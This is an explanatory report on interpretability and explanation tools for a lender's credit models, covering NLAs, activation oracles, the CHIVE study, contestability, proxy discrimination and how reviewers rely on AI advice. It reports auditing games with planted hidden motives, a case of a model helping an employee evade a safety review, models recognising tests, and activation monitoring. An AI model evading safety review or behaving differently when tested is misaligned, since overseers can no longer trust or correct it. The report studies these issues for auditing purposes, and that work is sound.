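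A single number in a model's activations rarely has an obvious meaning. The model may represent an applicant's missed payments using hundreds of numbers that also help to represent other things, so researchers need tools to translate activations into something readable. They also need access to the activations, which suppliers of hosted models do not normally give to customers.

Some tools only observe a model's activations, while others change them. The difference matters because a model can represent a fact without using it. For example, an applicant's first name may lead the model to represent her as a woman, and an observing tool could detect this. Testing whether this representation affected the decision requires changing the name or the activation and checking whether the decision changes.

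### Turning activations into words

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Each entry, called a feature, should ideally stand for one recognisable thing, such as late payments. If x is the activation, a typical sparse autoencoder calculates the features f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

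‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises lost information, the second penalises activating many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. For the word "missed" in a loan file, the output might be fifteen active features, each with a strength and a label. One autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write the labels and to help check them. A feature labelled "late payments" may also respond to late deliveries, which would make the explanation wrong even though the measurement is accurate.

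In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether researchers could avoid this extra training by using the model's neurons, the single units inside its layers. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

An attribution graph links features into a chain that leads to one output token. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones, and draw the strongest links. For the small firm that model C refused under the two-year rule, the graph might contain a strong path from the registration date to "refuse", or a weak path from that date and a much stronger one from the firm's overdraft. Researchers can then suppress the overdraft feature and check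 whether a refusal becomes less likely.

An attribution graph describes a substitute model, which may not work exactly as the original does. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests circuit tracing on a mechanism researchers already know, much as a lender can test an attribution tool on a planted rule. Trained researchers must interpret the output of attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

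A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in ordinary prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. A text that allows a close reconstruction should contain much of the information in the activation.

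Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The texts still became more informative during training, and could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it. But they can be false. For example, one described the context as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. A reader can catch that error by checking the original text, but can't check a statement about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes across many outputs and tries to confirm them by other methods. NLAs also take a lot of computation because they write hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 200 tokens per activation, describing a 5,000-token loan file at one layer would take a million tokens.

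An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on a model trained to play a game where it had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without using it. The oracle identified both the secret word and the aim of the game from the model's activations.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem with evaluating such answers. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader could. Asked why model C refused a loan, it might recover the words "two missed payments" and give them as the reason. The answer would be plausible but reveal nothing about how model C used the missed payments.

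| Tool | Output | What it requires | Observes or intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Active features with labels | Activations and an autoencoder trained on that model | Observes; researchers can also change a feature |
| Attribution graph | A diagram of the features leading to one token | Weights and a trained substitute for parts of the model | Estimates influence; researchers can test links by intervening |
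| Natural-language autoencoder | A text about one activation | Activations and two trained copies of the model | Observes |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question about a stretch of activations | Activations and a language model trained to read them | Observes |

### Finding behaviour that someone planted

Researchers often test these tools in auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and measure whether a tool helps an auditor find it. In one game, Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. Auditors with NLAs identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the data used to implant it. Without NLAs, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The relative gain was large, but auditors with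 NLAs still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular purpose. They compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. A lender could face a similar task if it bought a downloadable model that a vendor had fine-tuned for lending and wanted to know what else the training had changed.

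### The CHIVE study

Most of a model's odd behaviour arises naturally rather than being planted. *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, tested whether the tools also help to explain such behaviour. Its four authors had all worked on activation oracles, NLAs or both, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result. They built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

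CHIVE gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt, collects another 30 responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. After about 10 to 15 of these experiments, it writes an explanation, and a judge model scores how well the experiments support that explanation. Each investigation cost about $1.90.

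One investigation concerned an animation script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. The open model Gemma-3-27B described the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. Other pairs of names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also led to the error. Gemma apparently relied on the names instead of working through the formula.

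Other cases were closer to what might worry a lender. One model helped an employee evade a safety review because its standing instructions were to be "direct, honest, and bold". Its behaviour changed without that line.

The researchers used only the measured effects of the edits as an answer key, because the written explanations may be partly wrong or miss important causes. From each investigation they took up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims were still plausible, because the investigator had thought them worth testing.

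A predictor model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, the predictor could also consult a tool up to five times. This setup tests counterfactual simulatability, with the tool's output as the explanation. The table shows how often the predictor gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, across 1,294 claims about Gemma. Guessing would score 50%.

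| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, either. Letting the predictors consult the tools more or fewer times made no difference, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving each tool's prompts and settings.

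### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did use what they read. In one case, Gemma had recommended building a chatbot with a model that cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge whether adding a requirement to "respond to user questions in natural language" would change the recommendation. The NLA's texts contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from models that cannot, so the predictor concluded, correctly, that the added requirement would have no effect.

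In another case, the NLA misled the predictor. A user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name the user had never mentioned and that Gemma had copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The NLA's texts described a list of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

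More generally, the NLA texts mentioned possible causes and the behaviour itself but hardly ever connected them. The researchers checked 479 claims about edits that actually changed Gemma's behaviour. The NLA texts that the predictor read explicitly stated the causal link for only three of the claims (0.6%), and in 0.02% of the individual texts.

Weaker clues were common. A judge model found at least one clue supporting the proposed cause for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Most of the clues repeated what the predictor could already see in the conversation. The lender would face the same difficulty with a loan file. If model C refuses an applicant with two missed payments, "missed payments" will probably appear in a description of its activations, but it would probably appear even if the model had approved the loan.

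This also helps explain why results are better in auditing games. In the word-guessing game, the auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the conversation, and "tree" stands out. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, among many other things that had no effect, so finding it requires evidence of what influenced the behaviour. Success in the games can also depend heavily on how the researchers trained the hidden behaviour.

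The CHIVE result covers only predictors that read activations, because changing the activations or editing the prompt would have meant running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The study therefore did not test attribution graphs or methods that intervene. CHIVE suggests that the causal links may be missing from activations and require access to the model's weights or circuits, or that better tools could still extract them. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. In the main tests, the tools read activations from models with only 8 billion and 27 billion weights, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

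The study also weakens the common defence that these tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses even when their outputs are unreliable. It took four published cases in which an NLA had pointed researchers to the cause of a strange behaviour, gave older Claude models a description of each behaviour without the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. A lender puzzled by a refusal could therefore start by asking a strong language model for likely causes, then edit the file to test them.

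### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. The researchers showed Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B their own conversations, asked whether a given edit would have changed their behaviour, and trained them on the measured answers. Each model received more than 36,000 examples. The investigations for the smaller model cost about $26,000.

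The training carried over to kinds of question it had not included. In one test, a user asked whether someone in a story had behaved badly and added an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would have changed its verdict. Afterwards, it identified 82% of the cases in which this was true, with false alarms in 9% of the others. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations, identified 67%, with false alarms in 12%. The larger Qwen model still reported influence far too rarely, identifying only 11% of cases, with no false alarms.

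This improvement is broader than the one Hase and Potts achieved with planted hints, which did not extend to ordinary questions. But the trained models did not clearly beat Opus 4.8 on new CHIVE claims, and there was no sign that they used information about their own workings that was unavailable to other models. A different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations, so whether models can use such information remains an open question. A lender that wants such predictions may do equally well with a separate model trained on records of model C's decisions.

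### From explaining models to monitoring them

Developers are also changing what they expect from this research. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, but it now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

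One reason to read a model's internal activity is that its written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's team therefore sees a more urgent need for monitors that inspect activations directly. These can help find problems that someone reading only the model's text would miss, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood".

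A monitor can be useful even when it is too inaccurate to serve as an explanation. Suppose a model relies on improper information in 20 of 10,000 loan files, and a monitor catches 80% of those cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 16 improper cases and about 100 harmless ones. Reviewing about 116 files to find 16 serious faults is probably worthwhile. But if the lender treated each flag as a finding, it would wrongly tell about six in seven of the flagged applicants that the model had used improper information.

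Banks have begun to take an interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. The Risk.net podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) features two quantitative analysts at Barclays who have a method for monitoring AI with it. Such a method could help a bank supervise a language model, but it would not by itself provide reasons for refusing a customer.

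### What a lender can learn before choosing

Some of the tools' most useful findings for a lender are signs of information that should not be in a model's activations. If descriptions of model C's activations repeatedly mention an applicant's ethnicity when the file does not, the model is probably inferring it from the name or address. The lender can then change those details, run the files again and compare the decisions. It can also use the finding to choose which details to vary in its other tests.

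Signs that a model has recognised a test also matter, because the lender will judge its candidates on sample files. Anthropic found such signs in NLA texts for 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Nobody can check those figures with certainty. Still, if similar signs appeared on the lender's sample files but not on real applications, good results on the samples would be weaker evidence of the model's behaviour in use. The lender could then make its samples more realistic and repeat the comparison.

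A lender can make these checks itself only if it has access to the model's activations. Anthropic has released trained NLAs for several open models, which makes NLAs easier to try. With a hosted model, the lender would depend on whatever the supplier chose to test and publish.

For a single refusal, editing the applicant's file and rerunning the model usually takes less work than reading activations and is more informative. Comparing thirty runs of the original file with thirty runs of a version without the missed payments would show how much those payments changed the refusal rate. An NLA text that mentions missed payments does not measure their effect, so a lender that copied it into a refusal letter would be giving the applicant a reason that nobody had tested.

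## Whether an explanation shows that a decision is right

Suppose the lender does test its reason. Its boosted-tree model gives the applicant with €18,000 of debt and two missed payments a 60% risk of default, above the 35% limit. When staff rerun the application without the missed payments, the risk falls to 20%, so the refusal letter gives missed payments as the main reason. The applicant then finds that the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name. The explanation is still faithful, because the entries on file caused the refusal, but the refusal is wrong. The applicant knew from the letter which entries to check, but the proof of the error came from the credit record.

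### What makes a refusal wrong

The applicant in this example wants to contest the decision rather than seek recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should lead a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They leave aside disputes about the standards themselves, such as whether a 35% limit is too strict.

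A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is "normatively incorrect" if the applicant would have repaid. Nobody can know this in advance, so the lender sets a limit on risk and accepts that some decisions will turn out badly. A refusal is "epistemically incorrect" if the applicant's true risk, given accurate values for the inputs the lender uses, is within that limit. If the lender refuses someone who would have repaid but whose true risk was 50%, above its limit, the refusal is normatively incorrect but not epistemically incorrect.

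Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker findings, which concern similar applications and not the applicant's own:

| Level, strongest first | What the applicant can show | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about whether this person would repay | Facts the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given this person's true data and the lender's limit | Incorrect data, or conflicting models that are equally good |
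| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision on some similar application | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar application | A LIME coefficient that conflicts with a sound intuition |

The Anchors method looks for a rule such that nearly all similar applications that meet it get the same decision. An example is "a low account balance and a loan of more than 31 months."

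### What a surprising explanation reveals

People often hope that an absurd explanation will expose a bad decision. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in the German Credit dataset. A decision tree refused someone who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money helped. This conflicts with the reasonable intuitions that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision and that a larger loan should not be easier to get.

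If a model refuses one applicant but would approve a very similar one, something must be wrong with the model, but the mistake may be the approval rather than the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with an artificial model. In a slightly adapted version, each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals their true probability of repaying, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 50%. For scores below 0.5, the model's estimate is twice the true probability. An applicant with a score of 0.20 gets an estimate of 40% and is correctly refused. The counterfactual explanation is that a score of 0.26 would have led to approval, since the estimate would then be 52%. But the lender should refuse both applicants, because their true probabilities of repaying are only 20% and 26%.

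LIME gives even weaker grounds. The artificial model's estimate falls as the true probability rises above 0.5. An applicant at 0.60 gets an estimate of 0.80, and LIME correctly shows that a better score would lower it. The estimates in this range are wrong and move in the wrong direction, yet the model correctly approves everyone close to this applicant. A similar example shows that the decision on an applicant can also be correct when an Anchors rule conflicts with a sound intuition.

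All this assumes that the intuition is sound, but some intuitions are wrong. A lender may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income can come with irregular self-employment. The German Credit tree was also a deliberate example of an overfitted model. Freiesleben and colleagues let it grow without limit, and it was right in 68% of cases, when approving everyone would have been right in 70%. It illustrates the problem but does not show how often a lender's production model would behave this way.

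A nearby error may still justify a review. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision. They require only enough to trigger a review, which is a serious possibility of error. By that standard, an applicant who learns that a larger loan would have been approved has a good case for asking a person to review the file. The two papers therefore disagree less than their definitions suggest. Neither treats an odd counterfactual as enough to overturn a decision, and both conclude that applicants need more than the explanations lenders usually give.

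### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Incorrect data are the clearest ground for challenging a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the model is correct, and correcting the applicant's data reverses its decision, the original decision was epistemically incorrect. No lender's model is correct for every application, but the proof only requires it to be correct for the corrected one. The lender would struggle to deny that it is, since it approves other people with the same details. The argument does not help an applicant whose estimated risk falls from 60% to 40% after the correction if the model still refuses applicants at 40%.

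A counterfactual is an unreliable way to find such mistakes. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a ratio below a certain figure, she can spot the mistake because her actual ratio is already lower. But the bank might just as truthfully tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, which would not reveal the error. Showing Aisha the data on file is simpler and would let her check every entry. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let applicants run a limited number of altered applications through the model to see whether a correction changes the decision.

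The second kind of evidence is disagreement among models that the lender had no good reason to choose between, the Rashomon set of the earlier discussion. Suppose a lender could have trained any of 100 such models, of which 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve. If approval is right, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is right, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. In general,

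probability of error ≥ the smaller of the share that approves and the share that refuses

This result describes the random choice of a model, so it does not mean that this particular refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusing is right, the lender happens to have picked one of the 70 models that got it right. The smaller share also can never exceed one half, so the bound alone cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right, and it supports reviewing the refusal much better than reversing it.

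The theorem also assumes that the applicant's data are accurate and that the lender drew its model at random from the set. A lender that chose its model because it predicted better on new loans can reject the second assumption. A decision can also be wrong when all the models agree, because 100 models trained on the same distorted records can all make the same mistake, and the bound is then zero. Testing only a few models tends to understate disagreement. If 5% of all possible models would approve the applicant, a sample of ten will contain no approval about 60% of the time.

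A decision may also be right given the model's inputs but wrong once someone considers a fact that the model did not. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce earlier drafts of the essay, and a refused borrower can produce a signed contract for a new job. Freiesleben and colleagues support this point with a theorem that optimal models make no more wrong decisions on average when they have more information.

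The proof works only if the lender's limit is 50%. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and 30 of them would default. At a limit of 35%, the lender approves them all and makes 30 wrong decisions. A further document then divides them into two groups of 50, with default risks of 20% and 40%. The lender now refuses the second group, so it approves 10 people who default and refuses 30 who would have repaid, which makes 40 wrong decisions.

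The lender is nevertheless better off by its own standards. A 35% limit implies that it considers a default nearly twice as bad as turning away a good borrower, and the document has reduced defaults from 30 to 10. So the theorem holds if the two errors are weighted in that ratio. It still requires optimal models, but a real model can get worse when developers add inputs to a small dataset. It also assumes that the lender has the same evidence about everyone, but refused applicants will send only what helps them.

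In practice, the lender has no model that can process every document an applicant might send, so a person has to judge how much the document matters. Freiesleben and colleagues expect a negotiation in which the applicant has to argue why the new fact changes the risk. They think the lender has the most reason to listen when the model predicts poorly or is very uncertain about the applicant. They also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence.

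An explanation can help an applicant choose which fact to send. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to be low in iron, so the link between diet and fatigue is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the link does not apply to him. The explanation showed him which assumption he had to challenge. But to use it, he had to know about iron, anaemia and his own condition, which is why Huang and Grote suggest giving people a case worker as well as several queries that they choose themselves. The number of queries would have to be limited, because answers can leak private data or let someone reconstruct the model.

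### Justification instead of explanation

If an explanation cannot show that refusing credit was right, the lender could be asked to argue directly that it was. Górski (2026) defends this approach to credit scoring in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons that support it (the context of justification). People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, rather than a report of their brain activity or passing thoughts during the hearing.

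Górski argues that a list of SHAP values belongs to the context of discovery. Such a list was designed for developers, may not match the model, and gives consumers little they can act on, so presenting it as an explanation creates a "regulatory fiction". In Górski's view, a bank should instead set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and the reasoning that leads to refusal. The bank cannot simply point to the score, just as a Polish court that consults an expert must still give its own reasons, even though courts rarely depart from expert opinions.

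An applicant whose record wrongly includes someone else's missed payments is clearly better served by a justification than by an attribution of 40 points, which reveals neither the fact nor the rule behind the decision. If the applicant is told "you missed payments in March and April, and our policy excludes applicants with recent arrears", they can challenge both.

A well-argued justification may leave out the real grounds for a decision. Suppose the model refused a loan application mainly because of the applicant's neighbourhood, and an employee writes a letter citing the applicant's €18,000 of debt instead. The debt is real and the lending policy mentions it, so every sentence in the letter is true. The applicant pays off the debt, applies again and is refused again. Górski suggests that language models could write "seemingly convincing" justifications from the case data and the output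 of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. Such rules might catch a false statement about the debt, but they would not catch a true statement about a debt that made no difference to the decision.

The comparison with judges also leaves out that an appeal court may overturn a judgment if it rejects the judge's reasons, whatever the judge was privately thinking. Disproving the reason in a lender's letter has no comparable effect unless the lender agrees to reconsider. Górski mentions COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. Courts accepted that its workings could stay secret where there was a separate rationale for the decision. The separate rationale is a reasonable safeguard if it would have led to the same decision without the COMPAS score, but not if it was written to fit the score.

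Huang and Grote mention Dishaw's opposing view that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. American and European rules on the factors "actually considered" and the procedure "actually applied" support this view. A lender can address Górski's concern and still give the actual reasons by first testing which inputs changed the decision, then arguing why those inputs are good grounds for refusal. If the neighbourhood changed the decision and the lender cannot defend it as a ground, the model has a fault, which a justification citing the debt would only conceal.

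### Why a zero attribution does not rule out discrimination

Discrimination is easier to find when a decision is based directly on a protected characteristic, and a counterfactual can be good evidence of this. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. A tool that reports only the smallest change might return just the counterfactual about experience, but they argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the one about race.

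Checking one characteristic at a time can miss a problem too. A model that rejects a woman from an ethnic minority might also reject an otherwise identical white woman or minority man, yet accept an otherwise identical white man. Checking every combination of changes takes 15 tests for four characteristics and 1,023 for ten, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

None of these checks works if the model never receives the characteristic but uses something correlated with it. Suppose a town has two districts and 200 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. The model uses only the district, assigning a 10% risk to everyone in the north and 40% to everyone in the south. The lender's limit is again 35%.

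| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the north, approved | 80 | 20 |
| Live in the south, refused | 20 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 20% |

Half of the 200 applicants live in each district, so the average risk is 25%. For a member of group B in the south, the interventional Shapley value is exactly 15 points for the district and 0 for the group. This accurately describes the model, which would make the same decision if the applicant's group were changed. But group B's approval rate is a quarter of group A's. This adverse impact ratio of 0.25 is below the usual benchmark of 0.8.

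The observational version would give group membership a share of 4.5 points instead of zero. Knowing only that an applicant belongs to group B raises the expected risk by 9 points, from 25% to 34%, because 80% of the group live in the south. Once the district is known, group membership adds nothing. Its share is the average of 9 and 0, and the district gets the remaining 10.5 points. An auditor could therefore receive a correctly calculated report of either no effect or a moderate effect for the same model and person.

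Neither figure is enough to establish whether the lender has discriminated unlawfully. If 40% of southern borrowers in both groups default, the district helps predict risk, and the dispute is over whether the lender may use it. If southern members of group B default much less often than that, the model also overestimates their risk. The attributions are the same in both cases, so the lender has to compare approvals and actual repayments by group. Attributions can then help locate the input behind a gap, as they did in the FinRegLab study. With a language model, the equivalent of the district might be a name, a school or the style of a covering letter, which nobody will have listed as an input.

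### Whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes

Explanations may do little to help a lender's loan officers catch an AI's errors. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who received AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations, but most of that benefit came from the predictions. Compared with people who saw the same kind of advice without explanations, they did better by only 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16, across 7,706 participants.

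An effect of 0.09 is very small. If one person with explanations and one without were picked at random, the first would do better about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. The 0.09 figure may also be an overestimate. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Feature attributions had a small positive effect and counterfactuals had none, but the difference between the types could easily be due to chance.

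People can perform better on average by accepting more advice from an AI that is usually right, so better average performance does not show that they caught more of its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If the AI were right 80% of the time, these changes, taken at face value, would raise overall accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, even though people would catch slightly fewer of its errors. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

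SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only the AI's estimate of its chance of being right. The first version of their paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox", but an August 2026 revision dropped the phrase and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The gap is large enough to take seriously, but a lender should not base a policy on it.

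Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, ran a field experiment on a task closer to a loan officer's job. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage innovations alone, with AI recommendations, or with recommendations and a written rationale. The rationales may have led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the AI led evaluators to turn down proposals that an expert panel had favoured. The panel's preference doesn't prove that those proposals would have succeeded, but leading experienced people to reject what experts would keep is a bad sign for credit decisions too, where wrongly refused applicants rarely get noticed.

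Readers' experience with AI also matters. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong, text explanations misled 73.3% of people without AI experience and 36.9% of those with it. Bar charts were the worst format for the experienced group, misleading 59.0%. These percentages come from small subsets of the results, so they are better evidence that readers differ than that any one format is best.

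### Conditions that help

Explanations seem to do less harm when readers can check them. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an AI judged factual claims and gave explanations that picked out the relevant parts of the evidence. Participants who saw these explanations did not rely on wrong advice more than participants who got no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that appears to analyse the same experiment, with about 200 participants, found no significant difference in over-reliance between the types of explanation. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations. These results are reassuring, but they do not show that explanations reduced over-reliance, and *Show me the evidence* warns that evidence quoted selectively or out of context could be very persuasive.

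A loan officer can check "two missed payments, on 3 March and 2 April, page 4 of the bank statement" more easily than "a history of irregular repayment," because the first explanation gives the dates and page. But checking that page confirms only that the payments were missed. The officer still has to consider whether the model overlooked something on another page.

Findings from medicine are more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions, and 23 of them reported better diagnoses. Most of the studies compared performance before and after AI help, or used similar measures, so some of the improvement probably came from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people read radiology reports with AI help.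 When both the reader and the AI had been wrong, the explanation moved readers towards the right answer, perhaps because a bad reason made them reconsider. An experiment with physicians, reported by DHInsights, found that explanations written by a language model did not significantly improve accuracy, but the physicians became better at judging when they were right. That ability would help a loan officer decide which files to pass to a colleague.

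Feedback is the condition with the strongest support. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. When participants saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, people working with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than this baseline. When participants also learned the correct answer after each case, they did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range included zero. Haag's small positive effect is consistent with these results, because Haag compared explained advice with unexplained advice, not with the AI alone.

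Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback, and none varied it within the experiment. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly. The proposed mechanism is still plausible, because people who never learn when the AI was wrong have no way to find out which of its explanations to trust.

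Loan officers get unusually poor feedback on their decisions. A default can take years to happen, and the lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Officers could instead practise on old files, deciding with the model's advice and explanation before seeing how the loan turned out. But these files would cover only people the lender had approved, so officers would learn to recognise the model's mistakes on accepted applicants and get much less practice with the wrongful refusals that contestation is meant to correct.

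## Assessing explainability during selection and recording the result

Loan officers will not catch all of a model's mistakes, so the lender should look for them before it chooses a model. It should also test the explanations then, while suppliers still want the contract and have a reason to cooperate. The procedure has seven steps:

1. List the claims that each audience needs the lender to support.
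2. Check what access each supplier grants.
3. Choose a method for each claim.
4. Set pass marks before seeing any results.
5. Test faithfulness and stability on real applications.
6. Test the explanations with the people who will use them.
7. Compare the candidates that pass on accuracy and cost.

### The Information Commissioner's guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, covers some of these steps in its guidance on selecting an appropriately explainable model. Its *Task 3* advises organisations to consider the domain and the effect on people before technical factors, such as the kind of data they process. It lists 11 types of model as broadly interpretable, including logistic regression and generalised additive models, and four as broadly "black box", including ensembles and neural networks. By that list, model A (the scorecard) is interpretable,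 while model B (the boosted trees) and model C (the language model) are black boxes.

For lending, the guidance strongly favours model A. According to the ICO, the standards for justifying credit decisions largely require "fully transparent and easily understandable" systems, and organisations that process social or demographic data should avoid black boxes. The guidance still allows an organisation to use one if it has considered the risks, has the resources to manage them, and has supplementary tools that explain the model well enough. The organisation should also record how it made the choice.

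The guidance is weaker on how to show that the tools are good enough. The ICO suggests faithfulness, which it calls fidelity, as the main goal, and asks whether testing has shown that the tools inform people and do not mislead them, but it sets no particular test or pass mark. One item on its checklist is "We are confident that they are suitable for our application." A lender could tick that item for LIME on boosted trees without running any tests, even though LIME's reasons did little better than random ones on the complex models in the FinRegLab study.

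### Claims and the evidence they need

The lender should write down each statement it expects to make to each audience, alongside the test result that would support it, because "the model is explainable" is too vague to test.

| Audience | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | "Your missed payments counted heavily against you." | The risk falls by an agreed amount when the lender reruns the application without them |
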